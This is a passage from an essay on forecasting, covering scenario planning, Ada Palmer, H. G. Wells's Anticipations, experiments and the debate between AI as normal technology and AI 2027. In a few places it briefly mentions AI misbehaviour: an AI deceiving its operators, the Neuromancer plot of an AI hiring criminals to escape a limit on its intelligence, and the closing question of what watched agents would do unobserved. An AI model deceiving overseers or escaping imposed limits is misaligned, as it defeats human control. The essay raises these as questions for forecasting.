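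Companies that plan with scenarios have a similar problem, according to *The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking* (Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright, 2016). In the most common method, a team lists the forces that might shape the company's future, often more than 200, and groups them. It picks two groups that are both very important and very uncertain, imagines two extreme outcomes for each, and combines these into four scenarios. History comes in mainly through what planners call *predetermined elements*, such as the number of teenagers in ten years, all of whom are already alive.

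Bradfield and colleagues object that this covers only what will stay the same. They would add a stage of research into the turning points that brought the company or industry to its present state. For each one, the team would ask what people expected at the time, why they were wrong, and what would have happened if they had been right. Past surprises often involved an assumption that failed without warning, so this research is good practice for spotting the next one. They also welcome disagreement about the past, because managers who can't agree on what caused the last crisis probably expect different things from the future.

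The proposal is sensible, but it is supported by argument rather than by tests. Bradfield and colleagues quote Tetlock's complaint that scenario consultants offer only anecdotes when pressed for proof, and they describe the early studies of whether scenarios help companies as preliminary. They also say that the past has no predictive power, which goes too far, because we can predict the number of teenagers ten years from now quite well from the number of children today.

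### Petrarch's mistake

The Italian poet Petrarch lived through the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people after 1347. Ada Palmer, speaking with Liu and colleagues, says he thought war would be easier to defeat than plague. People have since made far more progress against plague than against war.

Petrarch's expectation was reasonable given the history he knew. He admired ancient Rome and could read about its long periods of peace, but he knew of no society that had learned to cure plague. Those societies were comparable because their doctors didn't know what caused it. Scientists identified the bacterium in 1894, and by the 1940s doctors had antibiotics that could kill it.

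Petrarch may also have contributed to the change unintentionally. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, Palmer says that he wanted philosopher-kings who shared his values but instead helped create a world that can cure the plague.

Palmer thinks people today have an advantage over Renaissance thinkers, who had only their own history to draw on. According to Foresight Institute's *Hope Drop #34*, a summary of another interview with her, modern readers can choose from an endless supply of invented worlds when they ask what might be possible. Such worlds would have helped Petrarch include the end of plague among the possibilities, but not judge how likely it was.

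### How Palmer builds a future

Palmer teaches early modern history at the University of Chicago. Her *Terra Ignota* novels are set in the twenty-fifth century. In The Browser's *Ada Palmer on censorship, science fiction, and Machiavelli's laundry*, she explains how she arrived at their politics. Her premise is a network of self-driving flying cars, invented in the twenty-second century, that can take anyone anywhere on Earth in about two hours.

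A couple can now live in the Bahamas while one of them works in Tokyo and the other in Buenos Aires. After a generation or so, many people have been born wherever their parents happened to find a nice house, and they feel little loyalty to the place. So countries stop being territories, and people choose a nationality when they come of age. They can change it within a day, so governments have to compete for citizens. Five people sharing a house may live under five sets of laws, though the town still decides who gives way at a junction. Countries without borders can't fight over them, so they compete through trade, sport and propaganda.

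Historians contribute partly by thinking over long periods. Palmer lets the cars operate for several generations before asking what has happened to citizenship. She also looks for an existing parallel to her result, and finds one in people living abroad, who are subject partly to their own country's laws and partly to local ones. In Locus' *Ada Palmer*, she lists other questions she asks of an invented society, including where its currency came from, what its staple crop is, how close together that crop lets farmers live, and how quickly news can therefore reach them.

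A reader can also find historical precedents that point both ways. The United States already taxes its citizens wherever they live, so a government can keep some hold on people outside its territory. But when millions of East Germans left for the West, their government built the Berlin Wall. Governments might similarly try to ground the flying cars long before they agreed to compete for taxpayers.

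Palmer told The Browser that a historian will always say that "X is the same but Y is what's different," which is a simple way to state what a past case can and can't support. For example, censors had to decide what to censor after the invention of printing and again with radio, though people who run social media often think they are the first to face the question. Palmer thinks the difference is who does the work. The Inquisition and the kings of France hired educated people to read and judge, whereas technology companies have tried to do it with cheap labour.

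Palmer also describes a pattern that her colleague Kathleen Belew calls the *early adopter effect*. Learning to use a new means of communication takes effort, and people well served by the old one have little reason to bother. So the first users always include people the old system silenced, whether a persecuted minority or the Ku Klux Klan. Palmer gives no count of cases to support a word as strong as "always". But she gives a cause for the pattern, so readers can check whether it applies to a new technology, which they couldn't do with a resemblance alone.

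### Wells and the one-hour journey

Palmer's story begins with how far people can live from their work. H. G. Wells (1902) began from the same point more than a century earlier in *Anticipations*, a book of forecasts first published in 1901. He chose not to write it as fiction because, he explained, a story has to be definite, so its author can't leave alternatives open.

Wells had already misjudged London's future in his own fiction. In *When the Sleeper Wakes* (1899), future Londoners live in one huge roofed city with moving pavements. He now admitted that he had reached such pictures by assuming that London's population, which had grown sevenfold in a century, would do so again. That would have taken it from about 6.5 million in 1901 to 45 million by 2000, packed into enormous tenements. The actual population in 2001 was about 7 million.

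For the new book, Wells replaced the multiplication with "an analysis of operating causes". People who work in a city have to reach its centre and get home the same day, and he assumed that hardly anyone would spend more than an hour each way. If so, a city's radius is the distance people can travel in an hour.

H. G. Wells checked his reasoning about transport and the growth of towns against the past. English market towns stand about eight miles apart in ploughed country and up to fifteen in grazing country, because farmers had to get to market and back in daylight. When Victoria became queen in 1837, London was already nearing the largest size a city could reach with horse-drawn transport. By 1901 it had spread along its railway lines, with houses clustered around each station.

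The areas in this table follow from his distances.

| How people travel | Distance in an hour | Land within reach |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | 4 miles | 50 square miles |
| By horse | 6–8 miles | 110–200 square miles |
| By the suburban trains of 1901 | 10–12 miles | 310–450 square miles, if there were stations everywhere |
| By cheap transport at 30 miles an hour | 30 miles | 2,800 square miles |
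| By the best transport, for richer people | 100 miles | 31,000 square miles |

The area grows with the square of the speed, so someone who travels 25 times as fast as a walker can choose from 625 times as much land. Wells concluded that a Londoner in 2000 might be able to live almost anywhere "south of Nottingham and east of Exeter". Even if a city grew from four million people on 50 square miles to forty million on 31,000, it would be about sixty times less crowded. (By the same rule, Palmer's flying cars would let people live anywhere on half the Earth's surface and still get to work in an hour.)

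Faster travel only makes it possible to leave the city, so H. G. Wells also asked who would want to. He expected gardens, healthier children and a house of one's own to draw families out, and shops, schools and theatres to keep them near the centre. He thought that better postal deliveries and the telephone would make it less important to live near shops, and that the telephone would let businessmen negotiate from home.

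Much of this came true. Inner London's population fell from about 4.5 million in 1901 to 2.8 million in 2001, while towns all over the south-east grew. By then a fast train to London took under an hour from Peterborough, 76 miles away, though still more than two from Exeter. Wells also expected special roads for motor vehicles, with opposing traffic separated and bridges where routes crossed. These roads were built, but later than he expected. He imagined an Englishman of 1910 reading that America and Germany had thousands of miles of them. Germany built its motorways mostly in the 1930s, and Britain opened its first in 1958.

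His biggest omission was the government's reaction. After the Second World War, British planners put a green belt around London, a ring of land where few people may build, so the suburbs had to stop and start again further out. He could have used a precedent from 1580, when Elizabeth I forbade new houses within three miles of the city gates. Londoners mostly ignored the order, but it showed how a government might respond when a capital spreads.

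Wells did worse on total population. He thought it "fairly safe" that London, Berlin and St Petersburg would go well over twenty million, and that New York, Philadelphia and Chicago would probably reach forty million. In 2001, London had about 20 million people if the whole south-east of England is counted, which a lenient grader might accept, but Berlin had 3.4 million and no American city came close to forty million. Wells had identified a cause that explained how far people would spread, but none that limited their number, and he admitted that he knew of no data on the subject.

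### Submarines and aeroplanes

The same book contains a famous bad prediction. Wells wrote that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except "suffocate its crew and founder at sea". He thought the air inside would make the men ill, and that they would be nearly blind and have little chance of hitting anything with a torpedo.

Experience until then supported him. The only submarine that had ever sunk a warship, the Confederate *Hunley* in 1864, was lost with its whole crew the same night. But in September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in little more than an hour, and by 1917 submarines were sinking so many merchant ships that Britain risked running short of food.

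Wells judged the submarine by the faults it had in 1901. The car was clumsy and stank, but he expected engineers to improve it soon. If he had expected the same of the submarine, his own argument would have led him to its use against merchant shipping. He thought warships that hunted merchant ships would not last long, because the telegraph would spread news of where they were and a stronger fleet would catch them. This depends on somebody seeing the warship, and a working submarine could stay hidden. Wells made this argument a paragraph before he dismissed the submarine, but he did not connect the two.

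H. G. Wells's forecast about flight was correct but too cautious. He thought that a successful aeroplane would fly before 2000 and "very probably before 1950", which gave his readers no hint that the Wright brothers would fly only two years later, in December 1903.

Wells was more wrong about what aircraft would be used for. In a footnote, he said that flying would never seriously change transport, because people live on the ground and get giddy in the air. Airlines now carry several billion passengers a year. In the chapter on war, he assumed that flying machines worked and reasoned that the army that controlled the air could watch its enemy's every movement, direct its guns and bomb the roads behind the front, while the other side fought blind. Some of his machines are absurd, including a sort of air-shark with a steel prow for ramming balloons, but he was right about the main consequence.

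Assuming that an invention will work can also mislead a forecaster. Wells made that assumption about moving pavements. He calculated that seven parallel platforms, each going four miles an hour faster than the last, would fit into a London railway tunnel and carry people at 28 miles an hour. He doubted that they would be installed in that tunnel, but he thought raised ones over the streets much more practicable. Moving pavements are now common in airports and almost nowhere else.

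### Putting people into the future

Wells worked alone, so nobody could object on behalf of the planners. A group can do better if someone plays the role of the planners. Shahar Avin, who studies global risks, compared ways of exploring the future of AI in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024) and concluded that people used realistic role-play too little. This table condenses the comparison.

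| Method | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Novels and films | Gives the imagination free rein | Pulls towards extremes, and writers rarely answer for being wrong |
| Books by experts in one field | Goes deeply into facts and arguments | Predictions tend to be poor, and experts disagree |
| Surveys | Records what people believe now; some biases cancel out | Doesn't reveal why people believe it |
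| Extending data trends | Uses measurements that few people dispute | Trends can bend or break |
| Role-play | Lets people with different knowledge explore a future together | Depends heavily on who takes part and who runs it |

These are one researcher's judgements, not measurements of accuracy, and Avin says no method beats all the others. The chapter led to a role-playing game, *Intelligence Rising*, in which players explore possible futures for AI. For people to play regulators and companies plausibly, someone has to know how these have behaved in the past. Yet Avin's list of experts who write about AI's future includes physicists, economists and philosophers but no historians.

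A role-play happens once, with one set of players, so it is hard to tell whether the premise or the players caused the outcome. Experiments can separate the two. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose turning science fiction's thought experiments into real ones by simulating a technology that doesn't exist yet, assigning people to different versions of it, and measuring what they do.

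The *Collingridge dilemma* gives them a practical reason to do this early. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, habits and institutions have formed around it and change is difficult. Social media is an example. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that experiments with a mock-up might have revealed in advance how it would encourage outrage and make users compare themselves with others.

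Their main example is the driverless car. From 2016 they asked people whom such a car should protect if it could not avoid a crash. People wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but they wanted to buy one that put its passengers first. If a government required cars to sacrifice their passengers when that would save more lives, some people might refuse to buy them and keep driving themselves in more dangerous cars, a second-order effect that a novelist might have guessed at. In a later experiment, the Moral Machine, people around the world made more than 40 million choices between pairs of pictured crashes. The pictures varied in several ways at once, which let the researchers work out how much weight people gave to each feature.

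Other experiments tested how people cooperate with machines. Participants played a repeated game in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by exploiting the other. People cooperated less with a well-meaning machine than with a human, and thought it acceptable to take advantage of the machine. Researchers started this work years before chatbots became popular, when it seemed very speculative.

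In the car park example, experiments like these can improve the 70%, the estimate of what would happen if the premise were true, but not the 30%. Even for the 70%, Rahwan and colleagues admit that the results can't yet be compared with the real world, and may never be. People are bad at predicting their own feelings even in familiar situations, so participants may not behave like the people who eventually use the technology.

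The simulation also contains the experimenter's own guesses. Someone who built a faithful mock-up of a submarine in 1901 would have found that the crew felt sick and couldn't see, and so would have gathered good data in support of Wells's mistake. An experiment lasts an hour or so, whereas Palmer's nations took generations to separate from their territory.

A large sample doesn't solve any of these problems. Forty million choices show very precisely what volunteers click on when they look at pictures of crashes, which may differ from what they would accept on their own street. Rahwan's *Science Fiction Science*, the project's web page, lists better reporting of uncertainty among its aims, so that such figures don't bring false precision into policy debates. Passengers now ride in driverless taxis and customers argue with AI agents, so researchers can count how many results from the early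 experiments have held up.

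## Applying both to advanced AI

Engineers needed more than two decades to build cars that could drive themselves on public roads, while AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, became better at chess than any human in a few hours. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the two and expect AI to change the economy at the slower pace of self-driving cars. A chess program can lose a million games without hurting anyone, but a car that is still learning can kill somebody, so its makers have to extend the conditions it drives in gradually.

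They make the most developed argument from history about advanced AI. People who disagree with them draw on novels, a detailed scenario, and sometimes other parts of history.

### Four stages, each with its own delay

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, a category in which they include electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have effects on that scale, spread over decades, because a new ability has to pass through four stages before it changes much.

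| Stage | What happens | What slows it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods, such as large language models | They crowd around popular ideas | For decades most of them neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | Errors cost a lot, and workers know much that nobody has written down | Self-driving cars |
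| Adoption | People start using the products and learn how | Habits change slowly | Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day |
| Diffusion | Organisations and laws change to suit the technology | Many people have to agree | Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century |

Their main historical example is the dynamo, which Paul David found took about forty years to raise factory productivity. They also warn that test scores measure only the first stage. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's hardest work is judging which strategy to follow, and no exam measures that well.

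In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) responded to people who expect AI to improve itself until it can overcome any obstacle. They argued that most limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. When the *AI 2027* forecasters asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they replied that it would look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

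They have since changed their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace. They use medicine as an example. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight (invented figures), patients would still wait eight years even if AI found drugs instantly. Kapoor and colleagues go further than many people by asking whether testing could also be faster, perhaps with computer simulations or different rules. This matters for forecasts because a delay that people can choose to shorten is a weaker structural condition than one they can't.

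In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were "nowhere close" to having AI automate their work. In 2026 they and Bommasani say they take the possibility seriously and have begun to test for it. They see a widening gap between open-ended tasks and tasks where success is easy to verify, on which AI has improved rapidly. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

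### The case that AI will spread faster

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. Its first objection is that slow institutions matter less if the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at cautious institutions, such as hospitals choosing software to detect sepsis, and found them decades behind. The reply points to doctors, 76% of whom were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions according to one study, mostly without asking a hospital's permission. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

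Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that such figures mean much. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which 12% of doctors said they had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Other doctors who "used AI" were having it transcribe their dictated notes. So two serious groups disagree about what doctors were already doing. Arguing about 2035 won't settle that, and someone has to count hours and tasks instead of users.

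The second objection is stronger. The AI Futures Project argues that AI companies are the adopters who matter most, because they can use a new model to build the next one as soon as it is ready, without a regulator's approval. David's factory owners never used dynamos to design better dynamos, at least not on any comparable scale, so electricity is no precedent for this loop. But the loop could make AI far more capable without affecting the last stage. To explain how the economy would then change, the group supposes that a very capable AI would help cut red tape by influencing officials. That premise is speculative and needs support.

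The group also treats some of the speed limits as assumptions. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so engineers may have needed two decades because their systems learned inefficiently from data, and better systems might take less time.

The 2026 essay *AI is not normal technology* adds a criticism about reference classes. AI's first effects may well arrive gradually, but that doesn't show that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet. The same reasoning would mislead someone watching the first weeks of an epidemic, when new cases also arrive gradually.

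Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* that even readers who accept the economic argument often reject what they say about safety. Accepting only the economic argument seems reasonable, because the history of factories has some bearing on how quickly firms will reorganise around AI but very little on whether an AI system would deceive the people who run it.

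### One revolution or six

People in Silicon Valley ask Ada Palmer whether they are so special that they have lived through six Gutenberg revolutions in a row, ten years apart. She tells them there has been only one, the computer. Liu and colleagues report that she compares its stages, from the personal computer to generative AI, with the stages of printing. Gutenberg printed his Bible in the 1450s, Luther's pamphlets came some sixty years later, and the first printed newspapers appeared in the early 1600s.

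Palmer concludes that people should study the last twenty years of computing more and the last five less. She also distrusts technology companies' comparisons to the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution, which she says they favour because people associate those periods with disruptive inventions. Ken Liu adds that an appeal to history can excuse the person who makes it, because someone who claims to be an agent of inevitable change doesn't have to answer for choosing it.

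A printing press only copies what somebody has written, whereas AI can write a text and decide who should read it. Palmer groups generative AI with the mobile phone because both grew out of the same invention. But a forecaster who uses earlier stages of the computer revolution to predict AI's effects needs those effects to have the same cause, and a common origin doesn't establish that. AI could be the latest stage of that revolution and still be the first to do the work of readers and writers.

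Her grouping also suggests, though she doesn't say so, that AI's effects will come faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's history implies. If the revolution began with the microprocessor in the early 1970s, AI arrived after most of the infrastructure was in place. Offices already have computers, workers already have phones, and a company can send a new model to all of them overnight, so the long wait may be nearly over.

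Liu describes another kind of preparation. He says customer service was a respected profession forty years ago, and companies then turned it into reading from scripts. After that, it wasn't very difficult to replace the person with a language model. In such jobs, managers had spent decades on the slow reorganising before language models were available.

### Ferguson's reasons for reading novels

Niall Ferguson has recommended science fiction for at least five years, but his reasons have changed. In The Spectator in 2021, he said that nobody can attach more than "made-up probabilities" to disasters such as a cyberattack or a dictatorship that runs on AI, so people should try to imagine them, as novelists have done for two centuries. By August 2026, in The Free Press, his reason was that no earlier technology, from fire to the internet, could have replaced humans altogether.

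In *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, Ferguson (2023) turned first to history, comparing AI to nuclear and biological weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear research under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and an arms race followed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 limited how many countries had the bomb, but Soviet scientists kept working on biological weapons after the 1975 ban. Ferguson concluded that a proposed six-month pause in AI development would achieve little, and that a complete halt had about as much chance as the Baruch Plan. As Neustadt and May would have advised, he also noted that AI differs from these weapons because companies do most of the research. In 2022 they produced 32 significant models and universities produced three.

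Ferguson then asked whether AI was really like the bomb, and answered that it "depends on your taste in science fiction". One reader might think of Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*, and another of Ted Chiang's lovable digients. Ferguson chose Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest* (2008), in which civilisations destroy one another because none can be sure of the others' intentions. He fairly describes how people argue, but taste in fiction is a poor basis for deciding whether AI is like the bomb.

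Readers can now check some of the essay's forecasts. Ferguson expected people to flood the 2024 American election with deepfakes (faked recordings and images). He also thought AI might drive people "individually insane and collectively into civil war" by imitating them so well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialised. They also wrote that "AI psychosis", in which long conversations with a flattering chatbot feed someone's delusions, had taken most observers by surprise. So Ferguson was early and roughly right about the harm to individuals, but so far he has been wrong about elections and civil war.

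He based both forecasts on real events rather than novels. The first was a historical analogy to what social media had done in the 2016 election. For the second, he cited a Belgian father who killed himself after talking to a chatbot for weeks.

Horses may be a counterexample to Ferguson's claim that AI is unprecedented. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million in 1960, because engines had taken nearly all their work. Horses couldn't vote, own shares or retrain, so their fate is a weak guide to ours. But it is a real case of the outcome that he thinks only novelists have explored.

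An unprecedented outcome can also arrive through events that have many precedents. Ferguson treats AI this way. In June 2026, two months before he called history "pretty much dead", his *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) described two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and found little sign of arms control. He published the paper through an applied history group that he chairs.

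In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debates about AI to Vernor Vinge and other science fiction of the 1990s, and call it a scandal that this science-fiction dream still shapes them. An idea is not false just because novelists had it first, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue with the example of the atomic bomb. The complaint is stronger as a warning about the range of ideas, because people who all learned the possibilities from the same few books will think of only a few.

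Farrell and Wang (2026), in *Does Silicon Valley Dream of Philip K. Dick*, think the present looks more like Dick's novels of the 1960s, with their deranged billionaires and machines that claim to be conscious, than like the space-faring tales of Asimov and Clarke. Choosing a novelist as a guide to AI has the same weakness as choosing a reference class, because the choice largely determines the forecast.

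### A scenario with dates in it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of reasoning more deliberately than any other work. Its writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster. The team extended existing trends, ran about 25 role-playing exercises and took comments from more than a hundred people. They wrote the story one period at a time, each following from the last, until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started again. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the result to make it readable. In one ending the leading company slows down, and in the other it races on.

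They say they aimed for predictive accuracy but admit that much of what they wrote is guesswork. The year in the title was their single most likely date for the arrival of human-level AI. Their median dates, with arrival equally likely before or after, were somewhat later.

In the story, a company called OpenBrain leads the field. AI agents gradually improve through 2025 and 2026. By the end of 2026, OpenBrain takes in $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion, and AI makes its software research 1.9 times as fast. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, China gathers its new AI chips into one enormous data centre. In 2027, OpenBrain automates coding, AI systems take over its research, and China steals OpenBrain's model.

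Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first year of the story with events.

| What the scenario had for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Agents sold as personal assistants struggle to win widespread use, while coding agents start to change programming | Much the same |
| AI scores 85% on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, by the middle of the year, up from 72% | The best score was 74.5% |
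| The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| A company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI got there in October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |

For each numerical prediction, they compared the actual pace of change with the pace in the story. On the coding test, for instance, scores rose 2.5 points instead of 13, about a fifth of the predicted pace. They put the overall pace at 65%, which depends partly on how they weighted the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule, so they averaged by category. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%.

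They then used the scenario to forecast dates. It puts the automation of coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence at the end of that year, 33 months after. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those become 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 and mid-2029. In a July 2026 update they raised the pace to about 75%, which would give August 2027 and the end of 2028. The calculation depends on events following the scenario's path at a different speed, which is the point most in doubt.

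During 2025 they pushed their own forecast dates back. But Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI agents had improved at coding faster than the team expected. In November, METR, an independent evaluator with access to some of Anthropic's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will become so good at research during 2027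 that a company would rather keep its AI systems without any human researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

Evidence from outsiders partly favours the authors. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. The public and people with excellent records on geopolitical questions underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, what the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

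Todd's comparison is about what AI can do, and Kokotajlo has a weaker record on what society does with it. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in which he predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Narayanan and Kapoor also found the technical predictions "eerily accurate", but said that the predictions about social effects were mostly wrong in direction, and that Kokotajlo had conceded this. The three science-fiction writers whom Arb graded had the same weakness.

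The good grades for 2025 therefore support the story less than they seem to. Better coding agents and rising revenue also fit the views of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected abilities to improve and economic effects to lag. The two sides disagree about what happens after AI can do the research, and the 2025 grades can't test that. As with any detailed story, one wrong detail, such as China's giant data centre, would not refute the central claim.

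### When will AI raise productivity?

Productivity is a good subject for both methods, because history offers close comparisons that would no longer apply under the speculative premise. Suppose a *surge* means that American output per hour grows by an average of at least 3% a year over some four-year period ending by 2035. The boom from 1995 to 2004, at 3.1% a year, would count.

Productivity took off about 40 years after the first power stations and about 24 years after the first microprocessor. The same delays after ChatGPT's launch in 2022 would put an AI productivity surge in 2062 or 2046. Even if the delay were half as long as it was for computers, the surge would begin around 2034, too late for four years of strong growth by 2035. A forecaster who trusts these cases might put the chance of four such years at 10%. Someone who follows Palmer and starts the count in the 1970s would go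 higher.

AI could also raise growth sooner, though by less. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor quote an estimate that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875%, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time people spent using it. At that rate, adding one percentage point to growth for four years would require people to use AI for roughly another 16% of all working hours. That would be a big change in office life, but firms could make it without redesigning anything.

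The gain would then stop. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare this kind of technology to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everybody had bulbs. They say the dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects on growth, the microscope because it made research more productive.

Next, name the assumption. In every past case, *people* had to do the reorganising, as factory owners and architects did with electricity.

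The speculative premise is that AI does much of this work itself. Imagine an insurance company that still handles claims as it did in 2015. Its manager asks an AI system to redesign the process. The system reads the manuals and ten years of emails, writes new software, runs it beside the old system for a month and reports the differences. What the AI system learns can help the next insurer, so the knowledge no longer spreads one site at a time. A new rival with a dozen employees offers the same cover for less, which gives the old firm a reason to hurry.

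The premise has second-order effects too, and some of them work against a surge. Customers also have AI systems, which dispute every rejected claim at no cost. The disputes go to courts that still have the same number of judges. Narayanan and Kapoor describe legal services similarly, as a contest in which each side's gains cancel the other's. Companies may also refuse to let their data help a competitor. So even if the premise is true, a surge by 2035 isn't certain, and 80% seems high enough.

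These two probabilities are invented, as is the weight a forecaster puts on the past being a fair guide. With a weight of 0.7, the chance of a surge is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%.

A weight of 0.4 gives 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 80%, or 52%. Two people can agree on what happened to electricity, and on what AI would do if it could reorganise firms, and still disagree by 21 points because they choose different weights.

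The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. That is at the low end of its range over the previous two years and well short of a surge. This fits the long delay but hardly refutes the premise, since the surge might still be a few years off.

METR's estimate suggests the opposite. At one company, Anthropic, AI seems to be speeding up difficult work that people used to do alone. But this should be easiest at Anthropic, because its staff build the tool and its product is software. METR measured how fast models improved, which is progress at only the first of Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of it.

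To see how much this should matter, suppose, again with invented figures, that slow productivity growth in 2026 had a 95% chance if the past is a fair guide and a 75% chance if it isn't. Suppose also that a finding like METR's had a 30% chance if the past is a fair guide and a 60% chance if it isn't. A forecaster who began with a weight of 0.7 would then change it as follows.

| Evidence taken into account | Weight on the past | Chance of a surge by 2035 |
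|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 31% |
| Output per hour up only 2.1% | 75% | 28% |
| METR's estimate | 54% | 42% |
| Both | 60% | 38% |

The productivity figure should change the forecast less, because we would expect something like it under either view. Better evidence would come from inside firms. If the old pattern is holding, AI use will spread while companies keep the same departments and procedures, as the Taftville mill kept its shafts. If AI is reorganising the work itself, output per hour should rise sharply first at new firms and in work that already follows a script, such as customer service, and the gap between new and old firms should widen.

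### What to read, and for which question

Neustadt and May's *Thinking in Time* is a good place to start when testing whether a comparison holds up, because it trains people to write down the differences before they act on the similarities. David's article on the dynamo helps with the narrower question of what else has to change before a new technology raises productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor help identify the slowest step between a laboratory result and its effect on people's lives. All three make it harder to believe that a development is unprecedented.

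Fiction is better than history for raising questions that we would not find in past cases. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), which Ferguson recommends, the law limits how intelligent an AI may become, and an AI hires criminals to free it from the limit. That raises the question of how a machine might use people to get round a rule. Chiang's novella leads readers to ask who will look after an artificial mind once its maker goes out of business, and Banks's *Culture* novels lead them to ask what people would do all day if machines ran everything well. *AI 2027* is also partly fiction. It is most useful to someone who asks what would follow if AI sped up AI research, and who writes down now which of its dates they expect to be wrong.

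In John Wyndham's *The Day of the Triffids* (1951), farmers profit from keeping walking, venomous plants for their oil until a strange light in the sky blinds nearly everyone. The narrator says that people had managed the plants well enough while conditions were to the plants' disadvantage. When a company says its AI agents are safe because its staff watch them closely, the novel suggests one of the best questions to ask, which is what the agents would do if nobody could watch.
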